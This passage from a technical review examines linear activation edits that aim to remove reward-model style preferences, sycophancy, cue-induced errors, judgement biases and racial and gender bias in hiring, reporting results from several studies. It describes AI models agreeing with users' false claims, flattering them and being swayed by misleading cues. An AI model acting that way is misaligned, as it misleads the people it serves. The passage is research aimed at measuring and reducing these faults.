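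The correlations are mostly weak, with average sizes between 0.08 and 0.12 for the five reward models, but a few are larger. All five gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The squared rank correlation roughly estimates how much of the variation in ranking goes with style, about 14% in the strongest case and 1% on average. Reward models don't always favour text typical of the language model they started from. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B started from Qwen3-0.6B, but its scores have a correlation of −0.05 with text typical of that model.

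These figures don't show that the preference is a bias, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may assign higher probability to accurate and well-organised answers than the other panel members do. In that case even a perfect reward model would show a positive correlation, and five differently trained reward models would be expected to agree. The results for Llama-2-7b-chat are better evidence of bias. Text typical of that model scored lower with Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21) and higher with DeBERTa (+0.16). Both reward models scored the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain both signs.

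Fein and colleagues classify style as a high-complexity bias and write that a simple global correction, such as a linear probe, "cannot work", because the signal mixes with content and depends on the prompt in nonlinear ways. However, they report no attempt to project a style direction out of any reward model. They tested only how well a linear classifier could detect style, and removing a single direction lowered its AUROC to between 0.53 and 0.62. This result doesn't establish how the edit would affect rewards, but it gives no reason to rule the edit out in advance. Unlike sycophancy, style has not yet failed the test that defines the high-complexity group. In most of the sycophancy experiments, the projection that made a reward model less likely to side with mistaken users also made it less likely to side with users who were right.

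## Sycophancy and other answers swayed by cues in the prompt

Sycophancy is harder to edit out than a preference for length, because agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore measured two kinds of agreement in their five reward models. Agreement is regressive when a user's wrong suggestion makes the reward model stop preferring the correct answer. It is progressive when the user suggests the correct answer and the model prefers it.

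### Reward models

On questions that the reward models could answer unaided, the rate of regressive agreement ranged from 23.7% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63.3% for DeBERTa. When the prompt suggested the correct answer to the same questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred that answer 99.6% of the time, but DeBERTa did so only 60.2% of the time. Some of DeBERTa's apparent sycophancy is probably instability, since even a correct suggestion often made it switch to a wrong answer.

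Fein and colleagues built a direction from prompts in which the user adds "I think the answer is" and one of the options. They took the difference in means between replies that gave the user's option and replies that gave another, then projected it out as they had for length. The table shows unweighted averages over their four question sets. Its last column covers questions that the reward model gets wrong without the user's suggestion, and shows how often it gets them right when the user suggests the correct option.

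| Reward model | Regressive agreement, before → after (%) | Progressive agreement, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |

The edit reduced agreement with correct users (progressive agreement) far more than agreement with mistaken ones (regressive agreement). On BigBench, AllenAI-Llama-8B's progressive agreement fell from 78.0% to 19.6%, while its regressive agreement fell only from 55.4% to 52.4%. The two rates rose or fell together in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, as one would expect from how the direction was built. The contrast used to build it puts replies that agree with the user on the same side whether the user is correct or mistaken,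 so the direction represents agreement and carries little information about whether the user is right.

Some of the loss would follow from any edit that made a reward model ignore its users. Suppose the score of an answer y is

r(y) = k(y) + a·[y is the user's suggestion],

where k(y) is the reward model's own judgement, the bracket is 1 or 0, and a is a bonus for agreeing. On a question that the model gets wrong unaided, k favours a wrong answer, and only the bonus can lift the correct one above it. Setting a to zero therefore ends progressive agreement on these questions. But it should also end regressive agreement, because there k already favours the correct answer.

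The edit only reduced regressive agreement from 44.0% to 38.4% on average across the 20 combinations. Either much of the bonus for agreeing with the user lies outside the chosen direction, or the projection also damaged the model's own judgement. AllenAI-Llama-8B's results on the maths problems point to damage. Its regressive agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while its progressive agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Removing the bonus and leaving the model's judgement intact could not produce both changes. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user is collinear with useful signals in the activations. In most of the reward models, a linear classifier could barely distinguish the two kinds of agreement.

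A weaker edit might have done better. If a reward model prefers the correct answer by a wide margin on questions it can answer, and a wrong one by a narrow margin on the others, halving the bonus would prevent many regressive switches and still allow a user's correction to change the preferred answer. Fein and colleagues tried several edit strengths for statements of confidence but only full projection for sycophancy.

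### Seven misleading cues in chat models

In a chat model, researchers can build the direction from what the model did with a suggestion instead of from what a reply says. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested instruction-tuned models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They put multiple-choice questions to every model with and without a misleading cue. The seven cues were:

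- a user's statement that a certain wrong option is the answer;
- a forged earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen the wrong option;
- a true but irrelevant fact that points towards it;
- an irrelevant but plausible-sounding argument for it;
- worked examples with wrong answers;
- worked examples in which a meaningless feature, the word "squares" at the end of a question, goes with the wrong option;
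- worked examples that reward judging a decision by how it turned out.

Only errors caused by the user's statement are sycophancy in the usual sense. Experiments with the other cues test whether the same kind of edit works on a wider class of errors, in which something irrelevant in the prompt changes an answer the model would otherwise get right.

A prompt counts as flipped if the model chose correctly without the cue but chose the cue's option with it, and as resisted if the model chose correctly both times. The direction is the difference between the mean activations for flipped and resisted prompts at the last token. Both groups contain the cue, so the direction does not simply reflect whether the cue is present.

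To test a direction, Gupta and colleagues built it from all but one of the question sets and used it to rank the answers in the remaining set. The average AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.82 depending on the model, against 0.50 for random directions. For the user's suggestion alone, it was between 0.76 and 0.88. To check that the direction wasn't merely predicting a particular letter, they balanced the letters in both groups. This changed the average AUROC by at most 0.041, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

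They then subtracted a multiple of the direction at every layer while the model answered. For each model, they chose the multiple that restored the most flipped answers while keeping, on average, at least 90% of the resisted ones.

| Instruction-tuned model | AUROC | Flipped answers restored (%) | Resisted answers kept (%) | Approximate answers gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 | 20.1 | 94.8 | 740 / 620 |
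| OLMo-2-7B | 0.76 | 15.7 | 92.8 | 1,120 / 280 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 14.6 | 97.7 | 760 / 260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 13.2 | 90.4 | 740 / 540 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 7.4 | 96.4 | 440 / 240 |

Random directions of the same strength restored under 5% of flipped answers in every model, so the effect, though small, is specific to the chosen direction. The last column is a rough estimate because it applies each model's average rates, which weight every question set equally, to its total numbers of flipped and resisted answers. For Qwen, the edit spoiled nearly as many answers as it repaired.

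The edit also lowers accuracy when the prompt contains no cue. The models originally answered all the clean versions of the same questions correctly, but after the edit their accuracy was between 94% and 98%, compared with 99% for a random direction. Qwen's net gain on cued prompts is under 1% of the answers and its loss on clean ones is at least 2%, so always leaving the edit on would lower its accuracy unless most prompts were misleading. Gupta and colleagues suggest switching the edit on only when a detector finds signs of bias.

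The direction predicts flipped answers well but restores few of them, partly because the selection rule limits how much damage the edit can do. The rule picks the most effective strength that keeps 90% of resisted answers. In Llama, it chose 0.1, although a strength of 0.5 restored 29.2% of flipped answers on average, four times as many. The stronger edit must therefore have spoiled more than a tenth of the resisted answers. In Qwen, however, no stronger edit restored more flipped answers than the chosen one.

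An edit can steer a model away from the cue's wrong option without steering it to the correct one, so a study that counted only how often the model chose the cue's option would report much more success than one that counted correct answers. Without the limit on damage, subtracting the direction lowered the rate at which a model chose the cue's option by up to 42 percentage points.

All of these results concern single-letter answers given without written reasoning. Gupta and colleagues mention a pilot in which models reasoned before answering, and the direction was much weaker and largely perpendicular to the one found without reasoning. Their edit may not work on the long answers that people usually get from chat models.

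### Whether the cues share a direction

A single edit could address all seven cues if they worked through one tendency to follow the prompt. How similar the cues' directions are varies between models. In Qwen, the directions for four of the cues (the user's suggestion, the irrelevant fact and two kinds of misleading example) have cosine similarities between 0.72 and 0.85, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In Llama, the average similarity among the same four is 0.07.

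The user's suggestion and the forged earlier answer have different directions, although both cues show the model an answer before it chooses. The cosine between the directions is at most 0.40 in any family, and in Llama it is −0.25, so there the two are partly opposed.

The directions are less distinct in their effects. When Gupta and colleagues used the direction for one cue to correct flips caused by another, they restored 21.9% of the answers in Llama, compared with 29.2% when they used the matching direction and 0.8% with a random one. In Qwen the figures were 13.3%, 18.5% and 4.4%. A direction from a different cue therefore had about three quarters of the effect of the matching one, even in Llama, where most of the directions are far from parallel.

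This can happen because, to first order, an edit's effect depends only on the vector's dot product with the gradient. If the gradient is (1, 0, 0), the vectors (0.3, 0.95, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.95) have the same first-order effect, though the cosine between them is only 0.09. Low cosine similarity between two directions therefore doesn't show that an edit along one will leave the other behaviour unchanged.

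### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Gupta and colleagues tested the base version of each model on the same questions. The table gives flipped answers as a share of all flipped and resisted answers, calculated from the paper's counts. Shares are fairer to compare than raw counts because the base models answered fewer questions correctly to begin with.

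| Family | Base model (%) | Instruction-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.3 | 46.9 |
| Gemma | 1.6 | 31.7 |
| Mistral | 6.6 | 49.8 |
| OLMo | 7.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen | 54.4 | 23.6 |

Four of the base models rarely followed the cues. Qwen's base model followed them more often than its tuned version did. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the training text and to write some of it. This may have introduced the behaviour before tuning, but comparing finished models can't test that explanation.

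A base model might represent the distinction between flipped and resisted prompts without acting on it. Most base models flip too rarely to supply examples, so Gupta and colleagues took the labels from the tuned model and looked for the same distinction in the base model's activations. The questions on which the tuned model flipped may be harder, so they repeated the test on prompts without the cue and subtracted the resulting AUROC from the original. In the four families other than Qwen, the remaining signal was between 0.01 and 0.09. Among the cues they could test this way, the signal was strongest for the user's suggestion, averaging 0.17, while the other five averaged 0.03.

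They report that tuning strengthens the signal three- to fivefold, but that ratio compares figures calculated in different ways. The figure for tuned models, 0.20 to 0.31, is the lead over random directions, not adjusted for question difficulty. The change in behaviour is much better established than the exact change in the representation.

OLMo's public checkpoints from several stages of training help show when the change occurs. By Gupta and colleagues' stricter measure, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The directions by then had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with those in the final model. In OLMo, at least, later training on preferences and rewards did not create most of the susceptibility.

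### Biases of judgement

A lower bias score is weak evidence for an edit if a random direction lowers it just as much. This problem undermines the main result of Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, who steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B against four families of bias:

- errors of judgement, such as sticking too close to an irrelevant starting figure;
- preferences that depend on the order in which two products or answers appear;
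- stereotyped guesses about people when the facts are missing;
- choosing the first option in a survey question.

In each of the four, something irrelevant in the prompt or its format influences the answer, but none is a test of sycophancy.

Huang and colleagues built the directions from pairs of prompts with different advice. For example, one version said that past cases are often a reliable guide to the future, and the other said that they are not. Linear classifiers told the two versions apart with 97.8% accuracy on average. An earlier design had added advice to only one version, and Huang and colleagues recognised that the classifiers were detecting the added text, taking near-perfect accuracy in the first layers as a sign of this. The versions in the new design are better matched, but they still differ in wording, and accuracy was still near-perfect across most layers for most of the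 families. A direction built this way may represent the advice in the prompt more than any tendency to make the error.

At the best settings, subtracting the direction reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%. Huang and colleagues also report that Llama lost less than one point on average across 25 benchmarks. But they ran those benchmarks at a strength of α = 0.1, which lowered the bias score by only 0.05 to 0.09, whereas the best reductions in Llama used α between 1.6 and 3.0. The results therefore don't show that Llama keeps its abilities at the strengths that reduce bias most.

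The tests on Qwen used stronger edits against errors of judgement (α = 2.2) and order effects (α = 1.8), which lowered average accuracy by 19.0 and 10.8 points. The edit against errors of judgement lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 50.5 points. Edits against stereotypes and first-option bias, both at α = 0.1, lowered average accuracy by 0.3 and 1.1 points.

A bias score of zero can be misleading, because a model can reach it while losing the ability to answer simple questions. In a preliminary sweep, Huang and colleagues brought the score to zero for every family in both models with a strong enough edit. In the same preliminary work, accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to 6.7% at α = 0.5 and to zero at α = 1 and above.

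Huang and colleagues also compared the learned directions with 100 random ones at α = 1.5. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and family, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.120 and the random ones by 0.113. No single difference was statistically significant, and in three of the eight combinations the random directions did slightly better. The paper describes the advantage of the learned directions as systematic, but its results don't support that. A direction learned for one family worked almost as well on the others, lowering the score by 0.13 compared with 0.14 for its own family. The simplest explanation is that any disturbance of this size disrupts the biased answers, along with much of the model's other behaviour.

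The paper reports that directions for the same family of bias in Llama and Qwen are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.01, yet the bias scores fall in a similar pattern as α increases. We can infer little from the cosine, because separately trained networks have no common coordinate system. Even if both networks stored a bias in the same way, we would have no reason to expect the numbers describing it to match. The similar response curves would also be expected if random directions produce the same reductions.

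A prompt reduced first-option bias much more than any of these edits did. Telling the models to ignore the order of the options improved their position-bias score by 40.5 percentage points. Similar advice to avoid errors of judgement lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

### True agreement, false agreement and praise

The reward-model edit failed partly because its direction combined deserved and undeserved agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions in chat models. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions whose answers the model demonstrably knew, and varied whether the user's claim was true. Repeating a false claim counted as sycophantic agreement, and repeating a true one counted as genuine agreement. They treated praise for the user, such as "You are brilliant", as a third behaviour regardless of the answer.

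In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. They then separate, and the cosine falls to 0.07 by layer 25. From layer 30 on, they partly converge again. The direction for praise stays nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The early layers apparently encode only that the reply matches the user's claim, and information about whether the agreement is warranted becomes available later.

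When Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic-agreement vector to Qwen3-30B, the rate of sycophantic agreement changed by 16.6 points, averaged over the layers they tried. The larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged only 1.0 point. The edit was less selective for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where a 38.8-point change came with a 7.9-point side effect.

The two kinds of agreement differ in whether the claim is true, but the vector must do something more specific than push the model towards false statements. If that were all it did, the model would also contradict users who were right, and genuine agreement would fall sharply. Instead, genuine agreement barely changed.

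The results are harder to apply to removal. The questions were easy and the model knew the answers, so sycophantic agreement started near zero and the main experiments could only increase it. Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected each behaviour's directions out of the activations, but they measured whether the behaviour could still be read from the activations, not whether the model stopped doing it. In the later layers, the deleted behaviour could no longer be read reliably, while the others still could.

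They repeated the steering on harder material. On questions that invite misconceptions, the unedited model agreed with a user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Steering changed this sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as the largest side effect. In conversations where a user keeps pressing a false belief, adding the sycophantic vector made the model stop challenging the belief 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. The two vectors were much closer in how many extra times they made the model reverse its position, at 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

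Earlier researchers had some success steering "sycophancy" as a whole, even though it comprises separate behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a difference in means taken over mixed examples overlaps with the direction of each behaviour in the mixture, so one vector can shift several of them at once. A vector built from only one behaviour may leave the others in place. For example, a model edited to stop endorsing false claims might still flatter people about their work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of what users have produced, which need not involve any change of position.

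People's perceptions of chatbots show a similar structure. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, though the three also share an overall factor. Raters disliked obsequiousness, liked excitement and were neutral about uncritical agreement. An edit that removed all three would therefore remove the excitement users enjoy, and might leave them less satisfied with a more accurate model.

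### Whether the findings conflict

Sycophancy can be linear and still resist linear edits, because experiments that induce a behaviour test something different from experiments that remove it. Vennemeyer and colleagues show that adding a vector can produce sycophantic agreement, which requires only one route from the activations to the answer. To remove the behaviour, an edit has to block every route the model uses. In the earlier example, where a behaviour comes from (1, 0) on some prompts and (0, 1) on others, adding either vector triggers it, but projecting out their average leaves half the response.

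The studies also derive their directions from different contrasts. Fein and colleagues compared agreement with disagreement, so their edit could not reduce false agreement without also reducing agreement with users who were right. A contrast between false and true agreement might make this possible, but only on questions where the network has some information about the correct answer. The choice of layer may matter too. Fein and colleagues edited the final layer, but in Qwen3-30B the two kinds of agreement are easiest to separate in the middle layers and partly converge towards the end. Reward models may be organised differently, and none of these studies tested a direction that separates false from true agreement on them.

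Different standards of success explain much of the remaining variation in results. Steering can make a model choose the cue's option less often while restoring few correct answers, and a lower bias score may reflect general disruption. A convincing removal would restore correct answers on questions where the cue had misled the model, preserve agreement with users who are right, leave answers to prompts without cues unchanged, and outperform steering along random directions. Gupta and colleagues came closest to applying this test. They used a direction built from cases where the cue had misled the model, and restored at most a fifth of the correct answers.

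## Demographic bias in word vectors and hiring decisions

Racial and gender bias in hiring seems easier to remove than sycophancy because the edit has no good version of the behaviour to preserve. A model should sometimes agree with a user, but it should never use an applicant's race to decide who gets an interview. However, first names, colleges and occupations all correlate with race or gender, and a network can infer the attribute from any of them. Linear edits have still reduced racial gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to under 2.5, without proof that they removed the attribute from the activations. The dispute over whether such proof matters began with word vectors.

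### Word vectors

A word vector gives a word the same position in every sentence. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues used differences such as "he" minus "she" to define a gender direction, then projected it out of words that should be neutral, such as occupation names. Each of these words then lay equally far from male and female words. Gonen and Goldberg reported in 2019 that the edited words still clustered by gender. In *Shielded Representations* (2023), Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov summarise this finding as the method covering up the bias without fully removing it.

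Both results can be true at once. Suppose the vector for "he" is (1, 0) and the vector for "she" is (−1, 0), and that a word's second coordinate reflects which other words tend to appear near it, such as office or workshop vocabulary.

| Word | Original vector | After deleting the he–she coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.9, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |
| receptionist | (−0.7, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| engineer | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
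| carpenter | (0.9, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

Every word is now as close to "he" as to "she", as Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted. But "receptionist" is still the nearest word to "nurse", and a classifier can separate the two pairs perfectly using the second coordinate.

A better choice is the difference in means between the two pairs of occupations, which points along (3, 2). Projecting out this direction leaves the four words on a single line, in the order carpenter, receptionist, nurse, engineer. No single cut-off separates the pairs, so linear erasure has worked. But the two stereotypically female jobs are in the middle, so a classifier that can select an interval can still identify them.

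INLP, introduced in 2020, repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out the direction it finds. It removes many directions this way and does not need hand-picked word pairs like "he" and "she". But when Iskander and colleagues reran it on GloVe vectors, a nonlinear classifier could still distinguish male-biased from female-biased words with 94.4% accuracy.

### What GPT-2 predicts after erasure

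Unlike word vectors, language models produce text, so one can check whether erasing gender changes what they write. Fabien Roger tried this on GPT-2 in the post *A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*. He trained a linear classifier on activations halfway through the network to distinguish sentences about men from sentences about women, then projected out the classifier's direction. A new classifier still reached 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's output barely changed.

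He then tried RLACE, a later method from INLP's first author and colleagues, which trains the projection against a classifier that is trained at the same time to recover the attribute. This also removed one direction, but accuracy fell to about 50%. The edited model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate.

Roger also scored how strongly GPT-2 preferred "he" in sentences about men and "she" in sentences about women, where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum. The score was 0.87 before any edit, 0.82 after projecting out the first classifier's direction and 0.73 after RLACE. The model kept more than four fifths of its preference even though a linear classifier could do little better than guess. The later layers were probably using something the classifier couldn't, such as a nonlinear trace or a signal that is linear only for certain kinds of sentence.

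Reversing the RLACE component instead of deleting it brought the score to −0.29, meaning the model favoured the wrong pronoun, so the direction clearly affects the output. Reversing is twice as large an edit as deleting, so if the output responded in proportion to the edit, the drop would have doubled and left the score at 0.59. The first-order approximation is therefore poor here, although some of the discrepancy may come from the score itself, which Roger designed to limit the weight of outliers.

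For most purposes, the score Fabien Roger calls a bias isn't one, because a sentence about a man should continue with "he". An edit that brought the score to zero would have damaged the model's English. A strong effect on pronouns also doesn't guarantee less stereotyping. In a note added to a later post about the larger model GPT-J, Roger reports that projecting out the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on gender-bias benchmarks.

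### Admissions and hiring in two small models

Hiring decisions allow a cleaner test, because a researcher can change the name on an application and keep everything else the same. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, wrote short profiles of applicants to universities and jobs. Each profile gave a few qualifications and a first name suggesting one of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino or White). Two small open models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, answered "Yes" or "No" to each profile.

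The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions on each profile, one per demographic group, averaged over all profiles. It ranges from 0 to 50. Instructions not to discriminate didn't help. One raised Gemma's hiring score from 8.55 to 20.34, and several stronger ones brought it to zero because the model then rejected every applicant.

To find where the models represent race, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search, which works as follows:

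1. Take two applicants, a target and a source, with different names and qualifications.
2. Record what the model decides about the target when the target has the source's name.
3. Restore the original name, but replace the part of the target's activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the source's part.
4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent until the edited decisions match the recorded ones.

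Step 3 computes h′ = P⊥h(target) + P·h(source), where P projects onto the subspace and P⊥ onto everything perpendicular to it. The search therefore looks for information the model uses in its decision, whereas a probe can also pick up readable information that the model doesn't use. The best subspace for Gemma had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions and reproduced the effect of a changed name in up to 85% of cases. It may contain more than race, because the lists mix male and female names and a new name can also change the applicant's apparent gender.

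The edit then replaces each applicant's component in the subspace with the average over all four groups. The edit is an affine map and applies only to the last token, at one layer.

| Model and task | Bias score, before → after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 → 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 → 5.31 | +2.3 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 → 9.58 | +1.1 |
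| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 → 37.84 | −12.5 |

In Gemma's admissions decisions, the edit shrank the gap between the most and least favoured groups from 12.3 points to 5.3, but White applicants went from most to least favoured. The reversal was much larger in LLaMA's hiring decisions, where the acceptance rate fell from 83% to about 20% for Asian applicants and rose from 50% to about 85% for White applicants.

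Removing differences between people within the subspace could have this effect if the rest of the activation biased the decision in the opposite direction. Suppose a name adds 3 to the log-odds of "Yes" through the subspace and subtracts 2 through the rest of the activation, for a net effect of +1. Removing the first part leaves −2, a larger bias with the opposite sign. Nguyen and Tan attribute the result to LLaMA's weaker representation of race, which is compatible with this explanation. Their best subspace for LLaMA matched the effect of a changed name less often, so more of that effect probably lay outside the subspace.

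Deleting the subspace worked better than averaging in admissions, where it cut Gemma's score to 2.60, but in hiring it made the model reject every applicant. The model also rejected every applicant in both tasks when Nguyen and Tan deleted a random subspace of the same size. Setting 500 coordinates to zero probably gives the later layers inputs unlike those in training, whereas the average is a much more typical value.

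They also tested whether the subspace found in admissions would work elsewhere in Gemma, this time by editing layer 11. The last column shows whichever control edit worked better, deleting a random subspace or averaging the whole activation.

| New setting | Bias score, before → after | Change in acceptance rate (points) | Best control: score, change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.28 → 2.67 | +4.3 | 3.95, +5.7 (random) |
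| Profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 → 3.11 | −37.2 | 6.52, +23.0 (random) |
| Race stated in the profile | 22.32 → 4.83 | +20.5 | 5.05, +16.2 (whole activation) |

The transfer to hiring is weak evidence that the two tasks share a representation of race, because a random subspace did almost as well, though Nguyen and Tan count the transfer as a success. Changing the profile's layout from ordinary sentences to bulleted lists made the edit unusable. The model accepted only about 4% of applicants after the edit, so the lower score is an artefact. When the layout changed from lists to sentences, the edit lowered the score from 10.94 to 6.44 and hardly affected acceptance. Nguyen and Tan call this asymmetry puzzling. In LLaMA, editing with the admissions subspace made the model hire everyone.

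### Realistic prompts in larger models

A much smaller edit, applied in many more places, transferred far better. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed one direction for race and one for gender from four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The models screened real IT CVs that differed only in details such as the candidate's name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

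When the prompt contained little else, the warnings appeared to work, and the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less. Adding Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture widened the gap, to 11 points in Mistral Small 24B. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, behaved similarly. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in these models' written reasoning, even when changing the name changed the decision.

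The directions came from an existing set of invented decision scenarios, not from CVs. At each layer Karvonen and Marks took the difference in means between the two groups, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to a unit vector u. They also recorded b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The edit moves every token's activation to that midpoint, at every layer:

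h′ = h − (u·h − b)u,

with one such subtraction for race and another for gender. Moving activations to zero instead of the midpoint had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on a General Motors prompt that told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, and on anonymised CVs where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college such as Morehouse or a mostly White university such as Emory. The directions were built without any information about colleges, so they seem to capture something more general than names.

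The cost depended on the model. MMLU is the broad test of academic knowledge, and the interview rates are for the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU, before → after (%) | Candidates accepted for interview, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

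Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of the bias. For Gemma-3 12B, that probably explains only part of the rise. The largest gap in the paper, averaged over the four warnings, is about 12 points. If two groups of equal size differ by that much, raising the less favoured group to the other's level lifts the overall rate by 6 points. Correcting a gender gap of the same size as well would bring the total to 12 points, but the actual rise was 13.5. The edit also seems to have made this model more lenient, and an employer using it would interview a quarter more people.

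Three differences could explain why this edit carried over to new prompts when Nguyen and Tan's didn't. The models here are several times larger and may represent race more consistently. The edit also covers every token, whereas Nguyen and Tan changed only the last one, so later layers could still get the applicant's name from earlier in the prompt. That probably explains why averaging Gemma's entire activation at the last token left the admissions score at 11.94, close to where it started. Finally, Nguyen and Tan fitted a 500-dimensional subspace to decisions in one format, and such a subspace can capture far more of that format's peculiarities than a single difference in means can. Neither paper separates these explanations.

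### Stereotype benchmarks

Benchmark results for gender bias depend heavily on what the score measures. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) asked eight chat models which gender a sentence suggested, and compared the probability of female words such as "she" with that of male words. They computed a gender direction much like a difference in means, but gave more weight to prompts on which the model leaned strongly towards one gender, and measured activations relative to the average on neutral prompts. Projecting out this direction at one layer lowered the bias scores from a range of 0.49 to 0.65 to a range of 0.02 to 0.37, compared with 0.05 to 0.60 for an ordinary difference in means.

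However, many of the test sentences state the person's gender, so a model that answers correctly gets a high bias score. As with Roger's pronouns, the score measures both bias and the ability to use gender information in the text. At 0.02, Mistral-Nemo-12B favours neither gender on almost every sentence, which means it can no longer identify a person's gender even when the text states it.

In a fairer test, the model fills in a missing pronoun in sentences about, say, a surgeon. On such sentences the projection still tracked the bias of the small model Qwen-1.8B, with a correlation of 0.82, but its zero point was wrong. Most sentences registered as female, so the edit under-corrected those where the model favoured "he". Cyberey and colleagues improved the result by re-centring the activations on the average of a third of the new examples and strengthening the edit by half. Using the direction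 in a new setting might therefore require sample text from that setting.

*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) steered models only when a linear classifier detected bias in the activation. The steering vector was built from 110 questions in BBQ, a benchmark that invites stereotyped guesses, by comparing prompts that ended in the stereotyped answer with prompts that ended in an unbiased one such as "Not enough information". Without worked examples in the prompt, the six models' accuracy rose by 11 to 25 points on BBQ and by 8 to 37 on UnQover, another set of questions about social groups. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matched alternative, the preference for stereotypes fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points, from around 70%. The vector may largely represent a tendency to decline to guess, which would help with questions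 but have little to do with which sentences the model rates as probable.

### Whether the remaining information matters

Gonen and Goldberg object that this kind of edit hides bias, which may be worse than leaving it visible if people then trust the result. The natural reply is that an employer needs decisions that don't depend on race, and has no reason to care whether a probe can detect race in layer 20.

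How much the leftover gender information matters depends on what uses the representations next. People publish word vectors for others to build on, and a nonlinear classifier may well pick up the gender information that a linear edit left behind. In a finished language model, only the remaining layers use the activations, and one can test what they do by swapping names. Karvonen and Marks's edit rescales the difference in means before projecting, so the direction it removes isn't quite the one that separates the groups' averages, and some of that separation generally survives. The edit is incomplete by the standard of linear concept erasure, yet the gap in decisions almost disappeared. For a fixed model doing a fixed job, the reply is therefore the stronger argument, provided that the tests resemble the job.

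That condition is hard to meet. The same models looked fair until the prompt included a company description, so even the unedited models would have passed a name-swapping test that left it out. A new kind of prompt or further training could also lead an edited model to use information that the edit didn't remove. Equal treatment is not enough either, since a model that rejects everyone treats all groups alike. Neither hiring study reports whether the edited models still preferred better-qualified applicants.

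### Nonlinear erasure

Iskander and colleagues went after the information that linear edits leave behind. They train a small neural network f to predict the attribute, with f(x) as its log-odds, and then move each activation x towards the point where the network is undecided:

x′ = x − f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

If f is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and the edit is the ordinary projection that INLP uses. With a neural network, the gradient depends on x, so activations in different regions move in different directions and the edit is no longer linear. The method then trains a new network on the edited activations and repeats the process.

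The tests of the method used classifiers that predict a person's occupation from a biography, with gender as the attribute to remove, and one that judges the sentiment of tweets, with the writer's dialect as a stand-in for race. The gap in the table is the difference between groups in the share of cases the classifier gets right, combined over all occupations or sentiments. Leakage is how often a newly trained nonlinear classifier recovers the attribute. Each cell lists the results with no edit, with INLP and with nonlinear erasure.

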